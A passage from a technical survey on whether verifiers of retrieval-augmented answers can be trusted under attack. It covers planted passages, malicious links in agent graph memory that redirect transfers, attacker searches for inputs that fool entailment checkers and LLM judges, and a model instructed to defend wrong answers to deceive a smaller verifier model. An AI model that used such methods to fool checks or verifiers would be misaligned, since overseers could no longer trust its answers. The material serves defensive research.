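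Kekatos and colleagues object that a source's reputation score comes with no derivation that others can check, no set of attacks under which it stays stable, and no calibration that would justify reading it as a probability. The same objection applies to rank. A system can still use rank as evidence, but a theorem that relies on it needs an explicit assumption about how often high-ranked pages are wrong.

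### When the missing passage matters

These assumptions all concern passages the retriever returns, but a false answer can also pass because the retriever leaves a passage out. Suppose the county archive's signed register gives 1923 by mistake, and a later signed correction gives 1932. If the retriever returns the register without the correction, every passage is authentic, k′ is zero, and the evidence entails 1923.

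An entailment checker cannot detect missing evidence. In classical logic, a text that entails a claim still entails it after someone adds more text, so the register entails 1923 whether or not a correction exists. Kekatos and colleagues call a verdict's soundness "vacuous" when evidence against the verdict is systematically missing.

A retriever can miss relevant passages even without an attacker. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) examines blind spots, where the position of an item's vector keeps the retriever from finding it. The language model gets no signal that anything is missing and answers from what it learned in training. Defences such as RobustRAG work only on the retrieved passages, so they cannot recover a missing one.

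### Selection integrity in graph memory

An attacker can also cause an omission without adding any text for the model to read. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) studies AI agents that keep long-term memory as a graph. The main system attacked in the paper, HippoRAG2, links passages to the people, places and things they mention. To answer a question, it uses Personalized PageRank, which simulates a random walk starting at items connected with the question. At each step, the walk follows a link or, with probability one half, jumps back to a starting point. The system returns the five passages where the walk spends the most time.

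An attacker who can add links to the graph can steer the walk towards passages that are genuine but wrong for the question. The agent then reads and cites only authentic text, and the links that changed the selection don't appear in that text.

Fei and colleagues compare two defences. Let G be the graph, and let G_auth be the same graph without links or other structure written by unauthenticated parties. The agent answers a(G) from G and a(G_auth) from G_auth.

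- **Provenance:** raise an alarm if the evidence cited for a(G) includes an unauthenticated item.
- **Selection integrity:** raise an alarm if a(G) ≠ a(G_auth).

The *divergence set* contains the questions for which all the cited evidence is authentic but a(G) ≠ a(G_auth). According to the divergence theorem, the two defences disagree exactly on this set. The theorem assumes that the agent always gives the same answer from the same passages, and that unauthenticated material can affect the answer only as visible text or by changing which passages are selected.

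The proof has two cases. If unauthenticated text is visible and drives the answer, the provenance check finds it, and removing it changes the answer, so both alarms go off. If all the cited evidence is authentic, the provenance check raises no alarm. Any difference between a(G) and a(G_auth) must then come from the selection, and only the selection-integrity check detects it. The condition "drives the answer" is needed because harmless unauthenticated text would set off only the first alarm. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem mostly follows from its definitions.

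A defence that only filters or reorders retrieved passages cannot close this gap, because every passage it receives is authentic and the passage the attack displaced is not among them. To recover that passage, the defence has to examine the graph before selection. In tests, two defences that scored retrieved records did no better than no defence. One that reordered them avoided harm in 7 of 18 cases where the attack worked through selection alone, but it increased harm overall.

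How the system selects passages determines whether the divergence set is empty. In PageRank, each starting point has a minimum share of the walk that new links cannot reduce. With five equal starting points, this minimum is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while Fei and colleagues put the share that an attacker can direct to a wrong passage at 0.05. A correct passage that is a starting point therefore cannot be pushed out, but one that the walk reaches only through several links has no guaranteed share and can be.

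To measure the consequences, Fei and colleagues had an agent make irreversible transfers on a test ledger, with no real money involved. They counted only the 499 actions, over three runs, that the agent got right without an attack. With malicious links in the graph, the agent sent 28 of these transfers (5.6%) to the wrong recipient, and the provenance check allowed all 28. One task asked where the ice hockey team captained by Zdeno Chára was based. The agent should have paid "Boston, Massachusetts" but paid "Boston Bruins".

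The attacker in this test knew the correct answers. In a separate question-answering test, an attacker who didn't know the answers did almost as well, causing harm in 4.0% of cases compared with 4.8% for one who did.

#### Rerunning the selection

Fei and colleagues' remedy, AuthSelect, follows from the definition. It selects an answer from the full graph, removes everything written by unauthenticated parties, and runs the same selection method again. If the answer stays the same, AuthSelect accepts it. Otherwise it uses the answer from the authenticated graph or refers the decision for approval. A link counts as unauthenticated if an unauthenticated party wrote it, even when it joins two authentic items.

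With AuthSelect, none of the 499 transfers went to the wrong destination, and response time rose by only 2 to 3% in tests without an attack. This protection depends on knowing who wrote each link. When AuthSelect could identify only 60% of the malicious links in the question-answering test, harm was 3.5%, not far below the 4.8% without a defence. In a small test of nine cases where unauthenticated links were useful, removing all of them eliminated their benefit, so the choice of when to ask for approval matters.

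The result applies only where untrusted parties can write to the structure of the graph, such as agents that share one memory or tools whose output is written directly to the graph. In 35 trials on one system, an attacker who could only add passages never caused hidden harm. Whenever an injected passage was strong enough to displace a correct one and do harm, it also appeared in the cited evidence, where a provenance check could find it. The trials do not prove that this always holds.

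Plain vector retrieval is immune to this attack because it doesn't use links, so the bridge attacker, who plants passages for a vector retriever, cannot use the attack. Graphiti, another memory system, has a method that reorders search results by their distance in the graph, and the attack displaced no correct items there in 28 attempts. Links could change the order of the results, but a separate text search had already decided which items were eligible.

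### A contract about coverage

AuthSelect protects the selection from unauthenticated links, but it doesn't ensure that the archive's correction is in the memory or that an honest search would find it. Kekatos and colleagues propose a *coverage contract* to address this gap. The contract would state that "every qualifying document in this source set up to time t was considered", and a monitor would detect violations while the system runs. They reject completeness over the whole web as a goal because nobody could establish it.

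For the bridge, the source set might be the county archive and two newspaper archives, t might be the previous midnight, and a document might qualify if it contains the bridge's name and an opening date. A search that skipped the archive's correction would break this contract. But a search could miss a correction in a third newspaper, one filed this morning, or one that uses the bridge's former name, and leave the false answer in place without breaking the contract. To guarantee truth, we must therefore also assume that the source set and the qualifying rule are wide enough to include whatever would refute the answer.

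The contract also requires more than ordinary retrieval provides. A retriever returns only the k highest-scoring passages, but more than k documents may qualify. Large vector databases use approximate search, which can miss some of the passages closest to the question.

### Proofs that a search ran correctly

Cryptography can enforce part of such a contract. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, consider an organisation that hands its database to an untrusted cloud company. They start from a simple scheme based on a Merkle tree:

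1. The owner computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of every record.
2. The owner then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one root hash remains.
3. The owner signs the root. Changing any record would change it.
4. For each search, the cloud company returns the records that the search visited, together with the hashes needed to recompute the root.
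5. The user checks the root against the signature and repeats the search on those records.

Repeating the search catches a company that stopped early to save money. But the evidence for one search took up 77.6 megabytes when each vector had 3,072 numbers, and the vectors made up 93% of that. Zhou and colleagues' system, VIDA, sends compact proofs of the distances instead, which cuts data transfer time by up to 99.2% compared with earlier methods.

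Their security definition resembles soundness, with "bad" meaning that the result differs from that of an honest search:

Pr[the user accepts R and R ≠ R_honest] ≤ negl(λ)

Here R is the result the company returns, λ is a security parameter, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. The bound covers every polynomial-time attacker and assumes that the database owner is honest. R_honest is the output of an approximate search, so it may also miss a relevant passage.

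Other systems deal with a provider who owns the database and wants to keep it private. In Qiu, Qu and colleagues' *V3DB* (2026), for each version of the database, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. If a user disputes a result, the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof that the published search procedure gives that result on that version. The proof reveals nothing else about the data. This would expose a provider who left out unfavourable items about a sponsor while claiming to follow the procedure. V3DB does not determine which version is current, and the provider can still refuse to answer.

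Such proofs are becoming fast enough for practical use. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) produces them for searches that move through a graph of neighbouring vectors, the standard method for large databases. It takes 0.8 seconds to prove a search over a million vectors and 2.0 seconds for a hundred million. The user can check the proof for the million-vector search in 40 milliseconds.

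Atlas guarantees the right result for the index the provider committed to. Avramov and colleagues treat whether that index is well built as a separate problem. A provider could build an index in which no link leads to the archive's correction. Every search would then miss the correction, even though the proofs would still be valid.

*TrustRAG* (2026) describes a lighter scheme that does not prove the whole computation. The scheme records a hash of the candidate documents for each question, takes credibility scores from blockchains, and lets others repeat the ranking over a declared set of sources. The service computes the hash after gathering the candidates, so the hash fixes which documents the service ranked but cannot by itself reveal one that the service failed to gather.

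All these proofs concern the party that runs the search, but the bridge attacker writes documents. Once a planted page is in the database, the search can return it with a valid proof, so verifiable retrieval doesn't limit k′.

It supplies much of what a coverage contract needs. A commitment fixes the source set at time t, and Qiu and colleagues suggest signed bulletins or public logs to settle which version is current. The remaining difficulty is proving that the search considered every qualifying document. Qiu and colleagues consider it impractical to prove an exact scan of a large database, because the proof would have to cover a distance calculation for every vector. A contract might avoid this by defining "qualifying" through exact fields, such as a bridge's identifier and a date, since researchers have studied verifiable queries on conventional databases for longer. None of the systems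 above proves full coverage for documents chosen by meaning.

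## How often the entailment checker itself can be fooled

Inferring a true answer from a passed check assumes that the checker accepts only claims the text entails. Real checkers sometimes accept other claims too. Suppose an attacker plants the sentence "The bridge's second track opened in 1952". This doesn't entail that the bridge opened in 1952, but a checker that responds to the shared words could accept that claim anyway. The planted sentence might be true, in which case a filter for false statements would let it through.

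The key measure is the false-pass rate, the probability that the checker accepts a claim the text does not support. An upper bound on this rate would establish soundness with respect to support.

### Why test accuracy is not a bound

The defence of Shen and colleagues uses an NLI model to find contradictions, and their theorem assumes limits on how often that model errs. Published accuracy on ordinary text does not establish those limits under attack. The model they chose, a version of DeBERTa, labels 91.2% and 90.8% of pairs correctly on the two test sets of MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of writing. It gets 70.2% on ANLI, which people wrote specifically to mislead NLI models.

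The error rate more than triples, from about 9% to about 30%, when people try to write difficult pairs, though Shen and colleagues take these figures as a sign of strong robustness. People wrote the ANLI pairs to fool earlier models, and judging by its name, this version of DeBERTa was trained on ANLI. Someone who targeted this particular model could probably reduce its accuracy further.

Even the 70.2% is an average over pairs that somebody else collected. Let D be the source of the test pairs, and let X be the set of all unsupported pairs of passage and claim that an attacker can bring about. A test on unsupported pairs estimates

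average over x from D of Pr[checker accepts x]

while soundness requires a limit on

maximum over x in X of Pr[checker accepts x]

Since an ordinary NLI model makes no random choices, a single pair in X that fools it puts the maximum at 100%.

Attackers can find such pairs by trying many. If 1% of an attacker's candidate passages would fool the checker, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which concerns judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful, calls this way of accumulating a judge's false positives a realistic and neglected threat. An attacker with a copy of the checker can run the whole search in private and plant only a passage that fooled it.

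Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of error. A checker that is right 91% of the time might make most of its mistakes by rejecting supported claims, which reduces completeness, or by accepting unsupported ones, which reduces soundness.

### Language models as judges

Recent tests of language models show how much the mix can vary. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 2,675 responses, which they were given together with the source texts. People had marked 943 of the responses as containing something the source contradicted or did not support. Five judges were decision models, which choose among fixed answers and give each a probability instead of writing text. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported responses accepted and the share of unsupported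 responses caught.

| Judge | Unsupported responses accepted | Supported responses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% |

The top three judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Perplexity Decider accepts more than five times as many unsupported responses as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna has the lowest false-pass rate of the four, but it comes fairly close to rejecting every response, which would make a verifier useless.

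Judges also do worst on responses with few or subtle errors, which an attacker would prefer. Perplexity Decider caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the responses with one error and 78% of those whose errors were all subtle. A judge's high stated confidence offers little protection. GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 69% of its mistakes across all five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested.

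Results are similar on LLM-AggreFact, a larger public benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven collections, with each claim paired with a document and a human label. In November 2026 the best published systems reached a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report results at that level for a three-model system that their company sells. On average across the eleven collections, the system accepted 23% of unsupported claims and rejected 18% of supported ones. Two of its three models, each asked once about the whole claim, accepted about a third of unsupported claims.

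Results were weakest on news summaries, which typically had one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text. One component model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the full system caught 33, partly because it checked each sentence separately. A planted page that is right about the bridge's length, builder and tracks but wrong about its date could likewise lead to an answer with one wrong detail.

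A stricter rule can lower the average false-pass rate. The GauntletScore system accepted 5,911 claims because two component models both found strong support, and only 74 of these were unsupported, about 1% of all the unsupported claims in the benchmark. But this route also accepted only about a quarter of the supported claims, so relying on it alone would lose most good answers. Even at a 1% false-pass rate, 300 candidate passages were enough for the attacker described above.

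None of these tests included an attacker, and studies with one find much larger failures. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against fifteen kinds of attack, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, summarises the outcome as broad vulnerability across tasks and model families. Most of this research concerns judges that grade the quality of an answer, so it bears on entailment only indirectly. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) is more directly relevant. It found that small verifiers lost much of their accuracy when an attacker reworded the claims, even though they had the correct evidence. In RAG, a language model writes the claim, but it may copy the attacker's wording from a planted passage.

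Defences against known attacks help against those attacks but may not stop others. The survey describes judges whose false-positive rate was close to zero after developers retrained them on one family of tricks. It also describes a commercial judging service that resisted the standard attacks but failed against a combination of methods. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from tests of fact-checkers that neither accuracy on clean evidence nor resistance to a single attack shows that a system is robust.

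### Certificates for word substitution

A certificate replaces the average with the worst case over a declared set of changes. In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, produced such certificates for NLI models, using a method called interval bound propagation. It works as follows:

1. **Declare the set.** For each word, list the allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues took up to eight words with similar meanings and removed those that made the sentence much less natural. The attacker may replace every word at once.
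2. **Turn each word into a box.** The model represents a word as a list of numbers. For each position in the list, take the smallest and largest value among the word and its substitutes.
3. **Propagate the intervals.** At each step of the network's calculation, work out the smallest and largest result that the incoming intervals allow.
4. **Compare the labels.** If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of substitutions can change the verdict. That is the certificate.

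There are too many combinations of substitutions to check one by one. The median review in a film review collection that Jia and colleagues also used had 10³¹ of them. The interval method needs roughly one pass through the network, but its bounds can be much wider than the actual range of results. Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the values (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6), and the network calculates twice the first number minus the second. The actual results are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The interval method allows any first number from 0.2 to 0.5 with any second number from 0.1 to 0.7, so its interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9. Later steps can widen it further. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

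Making the model treat all substitutes as the same word would be simpler, but it would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including both "good" and "terrible", because substitutes have substitutes of their own.

Jia and colleagues instead trained the model to keep its intervals narrow by including the worst-case bound in the training loss. They tested it on all 9,824 test pairs from Bowman and colleagues' corpus of photograph captions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that their simplest model labelled correctly.

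| Training | Correct after a search for harmful substitutions | Certified correct for every substitution |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| extra examples with random substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| interval bounds included | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The share of pairs that survive every substitution lies between the values in the two columns. For the model trained with interval bounds, that range is narrow. For the model trained on extra examples, the share could be anywhere from 7.7% to 68.5%, so the good result against one search method guarantees very little. Interval training lowered ordinary accuracy from 83% to 79%.

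In these tests, the attacker could change only the hypothesis, which is the sentence the model judges, and not the premise it is judged against. Jia and colleagues note that the method could also allow changes to the premise. In RAG, the premise is the retrieved passage and the hypothesis is the claim, so the attacker in these tests could not change the text that a planted page would supply.

These results are now dated. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) obtained guarantees for changed characters as well as synonyms at about the same time. But the intervals widen exponentially with the depth of the network, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to certify anything for BERT, which is far smaller than today's language models. Researchers then turned to certificates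 that ignore the network's internal structure, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes as applicable to any model. One such method, SAFER, replaces words at random many times and uses the most common verdict. This can blur distinctions the model needs. The causal intervention paper reports a case in which SAFER gained some robustness but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. That paper's own method certified 76% of film reviews and 91% of business reviews on the simpler task of telling positive reviews from negative ones.

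### A planted passage is not a small edit

Larger certified models would not solve this problem, because substitution certificates cover only close variants of an original text whose correct label is known. A planted passage is not a variant of any such text. For example, synonym swaps cannot turn any of the genuine passages about the bridge into "The bridge's second track opened in 1952."

After retrieving the planted passage, a system could still compute a certificate for it, which would prove that the checker's verdict stays the same when someone swaps synonyms in the passage or the claim. But if the verdict is wrong, the certificate proves only that it stays wrong under those swaps. Jia and colleagues could count verdicts that were both certified and correct because people had already labelled their test pairs, but a running system has no such labels.

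Certificates are an even worse fit for quotation out of context. Suppose the county archive's website reads, "The bridge opened in 1952. So says the old guidebook, which is wrong." An attacker could plant a page that quotes only the first sentence and credits the archive. Every quoted word is authentic, and the shortened text does entail the false date, so the checker makes no mistake. Kekatos and colleagues give similar examples, such as a genuine photograph from a different event or a real statistic attached to the wrong population. These attacks alter the relation between the evidence, the claim and the context, which a certificate for one piece of text cannot describe. Kekatos and colleagues propose, as an open problem, defining a set of allowed changes over all three together. Someone would then have to show that bounds over such a set can be computed.

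### What repeated questioning buys

If one check is unreliable, a system can ask several times and accept a claim only if it passes every time. Let q be the false-pass rate in one round and T the number of rounds. The probability that an unsupported claim passes all of them is

Pr[pass round 1] × Pr[pass round 2 | passed round 1] × … × Pr[pass round T | passed all earlier rounds]

This product is at most q^T if every factor is at most q. So the bound on the false-pass rate must hold in each round whatever happened before, including after the checker has been fooled. The table shows what happens with q = 0.1 and T = 3.

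| Errors across rounds | Calculation | Unsupported claims that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
| half of earlier errors repeat | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.5% |
| fully shared | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10% |

If every round makes the same errors, extra rounds don't help. At the 10% error rate, one in ten unsupported claims fools the checker every time, and an attacker who can find one of those claims always succeeds.

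Using a different model in each round makes the errors less similar, but not independent. Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on 4% of the 2,675 responses that Liu and colleagues tested. Given the error rates in the table above, both would have been wrong on only about 1.3% if their errors had been independent among the supported responses and among the unsupported ones. These mistakes occurred without an attacker, who would look for passages that fool both models.

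#### A theorem with the right condition

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves a soundness theorem whose condition does hold after any history. A person questions a language model about a fixed statement, such as "this conference schedule has no conflicts", and rejects the statement as soon as a check fails. Two numbers describe round m:

- q_m is an upper bound on the probability that a correctly performed check passes a false statement.
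- c_m is a lower bound on the probability that the person performs the check correctly.

Even if every wrongly performed check passes, a false statement passes round m with probability at most

q̄_m = 1 − c_m(1 − q_m)

The person keeps a running score M that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄_m, and a failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts the statement once M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate they are willing to tolerate. The theorem states that, for every false statement and every strategy the language model might use,

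Pr[the person accepts] ≤ δ

When the statement is false, M grows by a factor of 1/q̄_m with probability at most q̄_m and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and is never expected to rise has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

With q_m = 0.1 and perfect checking, three passes bring M to 1,000, which matches the 0.1% for independent errors. If the person checks correctly only 90% of the time, q̄_m rises to 0.19 and the bound after three passes is about 0.7%. Each round can also reject a true statement. If the language model answers adequately 95% of the time and the person checks correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true statement survives three rounds is only about 74%.

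The theorem takes as given bounds q_m and c_m that must hold for every strategy and every history. In the schedule example, the person lists all J requirements that a schedule without conflicts must meet and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, a correct check finds the problem with probability at least 1/J, whatever the language model says, so q_m = 1 − 1/J. This bound can be weak. With 100 requirements, 90% correct checking and δ = 5%, the person needs more than 300 passed checks.

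We could apply the theorem to support by taking the statement to be "these passages entail this claim", but nobody has a comparable way to obtain q_m when a language model judges entailment. Checking a randomly chosen claim from an answer would give a known chance of *selecting* the unsupported one, but the system would still need a bound on how often the judge passes it. According to the paper, a model can serve as a checker in this protocol only if its chance of passing a false statement has a bound for every strategy, and an average success rate is no evidence of one.

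#### Language models in the verifier's role

Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc also wrote *Trust but Verify*, in which one language model defends an answer and another challenges it. They give q^T as the classical soundness bound but don't claim that it holds for their own system.

The paper on deliberation compares how often verifiers accepted answers that the defending model never changed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the defender, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong answers (15%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32%), but only 24 of 96 correct ones (25%). Haiku's false-pass rate roughly doubled on the harder questions, and it no longer accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. Newer models would presumably do better on these questions, but an attacker who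 can choose the subject will look for one that the verifier doesn't understand.

The researchers also told Sonnet the correct answers to 198 GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of these defences (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. According to the paper, 9.1% cannot be used as the false-pass rate in the theorem, because the test covers two ways of deceiving the verifier and the theorem needs a bound for all of them.

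## Logical proofs and the step of translating text into logic

No one has found a way to bound how often a language model accepts a claim that the text doesn't entail. A correctly implemented logic solver never makes this error with formulas. But passages and claims are sentences, so something, usually a language model, must first translate them into formulas.

### What a solver proves

Let P be the formula for a passage and C the formula for a claim. The solver looks for a situation in which P is true and C is false, so it tests whether anything satisfies

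P ∧ ¬C

If no case makes P true and C false, P entails C. If such a case exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. On hard formulas the solver may return "unknown", and a careful system then abstains.

For example, the passage "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932" becomes "year = 1932 and month = 5", and the claim that it opened in 1932 becomes "year = 1932". The entailment holds because no year can both equal 1932 and differ from it. An attacker cannot use clever wording to cause an error in the solver, because the solver receives only the formulas.

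### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an attacker plants the sentence "By 1952 the bridge was open to traffic." The sentence is true of a bridge that opened in 1932, but the language model uses it to draft the answer 1952.

| | Faithful translation | "By" misread as "in" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | year ≤ 1952 | year = 1952 |
| Claim | year = 1952 | year = 1952 |
| Solver's result | not entailed (counterexample: 1932) | entailed |

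The solver's proof is valid in both cases, but the second proof is about a statement that the original text doesn't make. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it withstands scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

Some sentences can't be translated faithfully into a single formula until someone fills in missing details. Kekatos and colleagues give the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". A fall from 5% to 4.5% is a relative fall of 10%, but a reader might take the sentence to mean a fall of ten percentage points. The verdict also depends on the population, the exact period and which revision of the data is used. They found no generally adopted language for stating such details, and no study of how often translation goes wrong in fact-checking.

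Translating a formula back into text can help reveal mistranslations. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett turn a statement into a formula, turn the formula back into a sentence, and translate that sentence into a second formula. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, they count this as evidence that the translation is faithful. It isn't proof, because an error in the first step can go undetected. In the bridge example, the first translation drops the word "by" and produces "year = 1952". This becomes "The bridge opened in 1952", which becomes "year = 1952" again, so the formulas agree despite the error.

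### Requiring several translations to agree

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which compares translations by different models. The published figures come from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues. Nearly all of these researchers work for Amazon, which has a commercial interest in the result.

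ARc translates a policy document into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. Three language models then separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, ARc gives a verdict only if all three translations agree. It approves the answer if the rules and premises together entail the conclusion. It also reports premises that contradict the rules, because a contradiction entails any conclusion.

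An and colleagues use an invented park to show what the solver adds. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and a chatbot says no. The ordinary price with tax is $35.75, but the senior can buy $15 of park credit for $9, which lowers the total to about $35.34 even though using credit reduces the senior discount. The solver found this counterexample, while two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

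The table shows results on a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic, where an answer is valid if it follows from the policy.

| Checker | Invalid answers approved | Valid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 6.3% | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

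Amazon's headline figure is "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as 1 − r, where r is the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. ARc made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%, but it approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. The soundness figure is also an average measured without an attacker. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), which discusses the service, calls the low approval rate an intentional sacrifice and a significant pitfall.

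Requiring the three translations to agree on the answer reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Since the solver's step is exact, the remaining ten must come from the translations or from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. If the translations had gone wrong independently, almost no wrong approvals would have survived. The models may make the same misreadings, or the rules may misstate the policy. Agreement cannot reveal a mistake in the rules because all three translations use the same ones.

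### Errors on the safe side

An entailment check can tolerate an imperfect translation if the errors fall on the safe side. Let φ_P be the formula for the passage and φ_C the formula for the claim. The passage entails the claim if every link in this chain holds:

passage ⊨ φ_P ⊨ φ_C ⊨ claim

The solver proves that φ_P, the logical translation of the passage, entails φ_C, the translation of the claim (written φ_P ⊨ φ_C). For this to show that the passage entails the claim, the passage must also entail φ_P, and φ_C must entail the claim. Translating "by 1952" in the passage as "year = 1952" means the passage no longer entails φ_P, because "by 1952" also allows earlier years.

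In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) present a method for both kinds of one-sided translation. A formula is *sufficient* if it entails the statement and *necessary* if the statement entails it. Both authors work at Amazon Web Services, and they designed the method for checking cloud configurations, not retrieved passages.

One of their examples is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". The context is a regulated environment that requires at least two independent layers of authentication. The method works as follows:

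1. **Generate candidates.** A language model writes several formulas for the rule. Here, one requires certificates and a signed token, one requires certificates and an approved network address, one requires only certificates, and one accepts any valid credentials.
2. **Order them by strength.** A solver merges equivalent formulas and draws an edge from u to v whenever u entails v but v doesn't entail u. Both two-part formulas point to "certificates", which points to "any credentials". The result is an *Entailment Graph*. The method adds the formula False, which entails everything, at the strong end and True, which everything entails, at the weak end.
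3. **Search downward.** The search starts at False and moves towards weaker formulas. Before each step from u to v, it asks a language model, called the oracle, whether the extra cases that v allows still satisfy the rule. In the example, the oracle accepts both two-part formulas but rejects the step to certificates alone, which are only one layer. The formulas where the search stops are the *sufficient frontier*, the weakest candidates that guarantee the rule.
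4. **Search upward.** A second search starts at True and moves towards stronger formulas. Before each step, it asks whether the rule guarantees what the stronger formula adds. It stops at the *necessary frontier*, the strongest candidates that the rule guarantees.

If s is the rule and ctx the context, the two questions are:

- **Downward, from u to v:** does (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ ctx ⊨ s?
- **Upward, from v to u:** does s ∧ ctx ⊨ (v ⇒ u)?

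The downward question is enough because v is equivalent to "u, or v without u". If u guarantees the rule, v guarantees it exactly when "v without u" does.

The safety theorem states that if the oracle never accepts a check that fails, every formula on the sufficient frontier entails the rule in its context, and the rule entails every formula on the necessary frontier. The downward proof starts from False, which entails everything, and each accepted step preserves this property. The upward proof is symmetric. A wrong rejection only stops a search early, leaving a formula that is still safe but stricter or less informative than it could be. Safety does not depend on the quality of the candidates. If the oracle also accepts every check that holds, the frontiers are the best that the candidates allow. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

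Their payment example also shows how easily an oracle might break the assumption. In the upward search, the oracle accepts that the rule guarantees certificates. But a signed token and an approved address also seem to be two independent layers, and neither uses certificates. If so, the oracle is wrong to accept, and the necessary frontier is unsafe.

#### How the method performed

Acar and Goldweber tested the sufficient side on 64 safety properties of Amazon's cloud. For 44, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, test deployments confirmed what each property allows, and a human expert then judged the selections. A selection is unsafe if it would let a violation through.

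| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| same oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The majority vote baseline chooses the formula that the model wrote most often, counting equivalent versions together, and was unsafe in 25% of cases. The Universal Self-Consistency baseline, which uses a language model to pick the candidate most consistent with the others, was unsafe in 10%.

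A vote can pick the wrong meaning of "all", as it did for the property that all methods in a web interface must have logging enabled. Four of ten candidates meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and all have logging". The first reading won the vote, so an interface with no methods configured would pass, although Amazon treats that as a violation.

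For the last row of the table, Acar and Goldweber asked the same oracle directly whether each candidate guaranteed the property. It made many more errors on these broad questions than on the narrow ones about the difference between two formulas. This is good evidence that the graph helps, but there were only 20 cases. A method that made an unsafe selection 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 20 cases.

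A larger test used 152 statements, including altered versions of the original properties. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 13 of the method's selections as suspect. Manual inspection confirmed that three were unsafe because the oracle had wrongly accepted a step. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count these as abstentions, but the software did return formulas, because it skipped the theorem's first question and assumed that the strongest candidates were sufficient. Three is a lower bound on the number of unsafe selections, since nobody inspected the unflagged ones and the model that did the flagging had also written the candidates and answered the oracle's questions.

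They also tested the theorem's assumption that the oracle never wrongly accepts a check. Of 30 checks that the oracle accepted in the 20-case study, a solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide seven. The wrong acceptance did not affect the final selection, but it violated the assumption.

#### Why the theorem does not cover planted evidence

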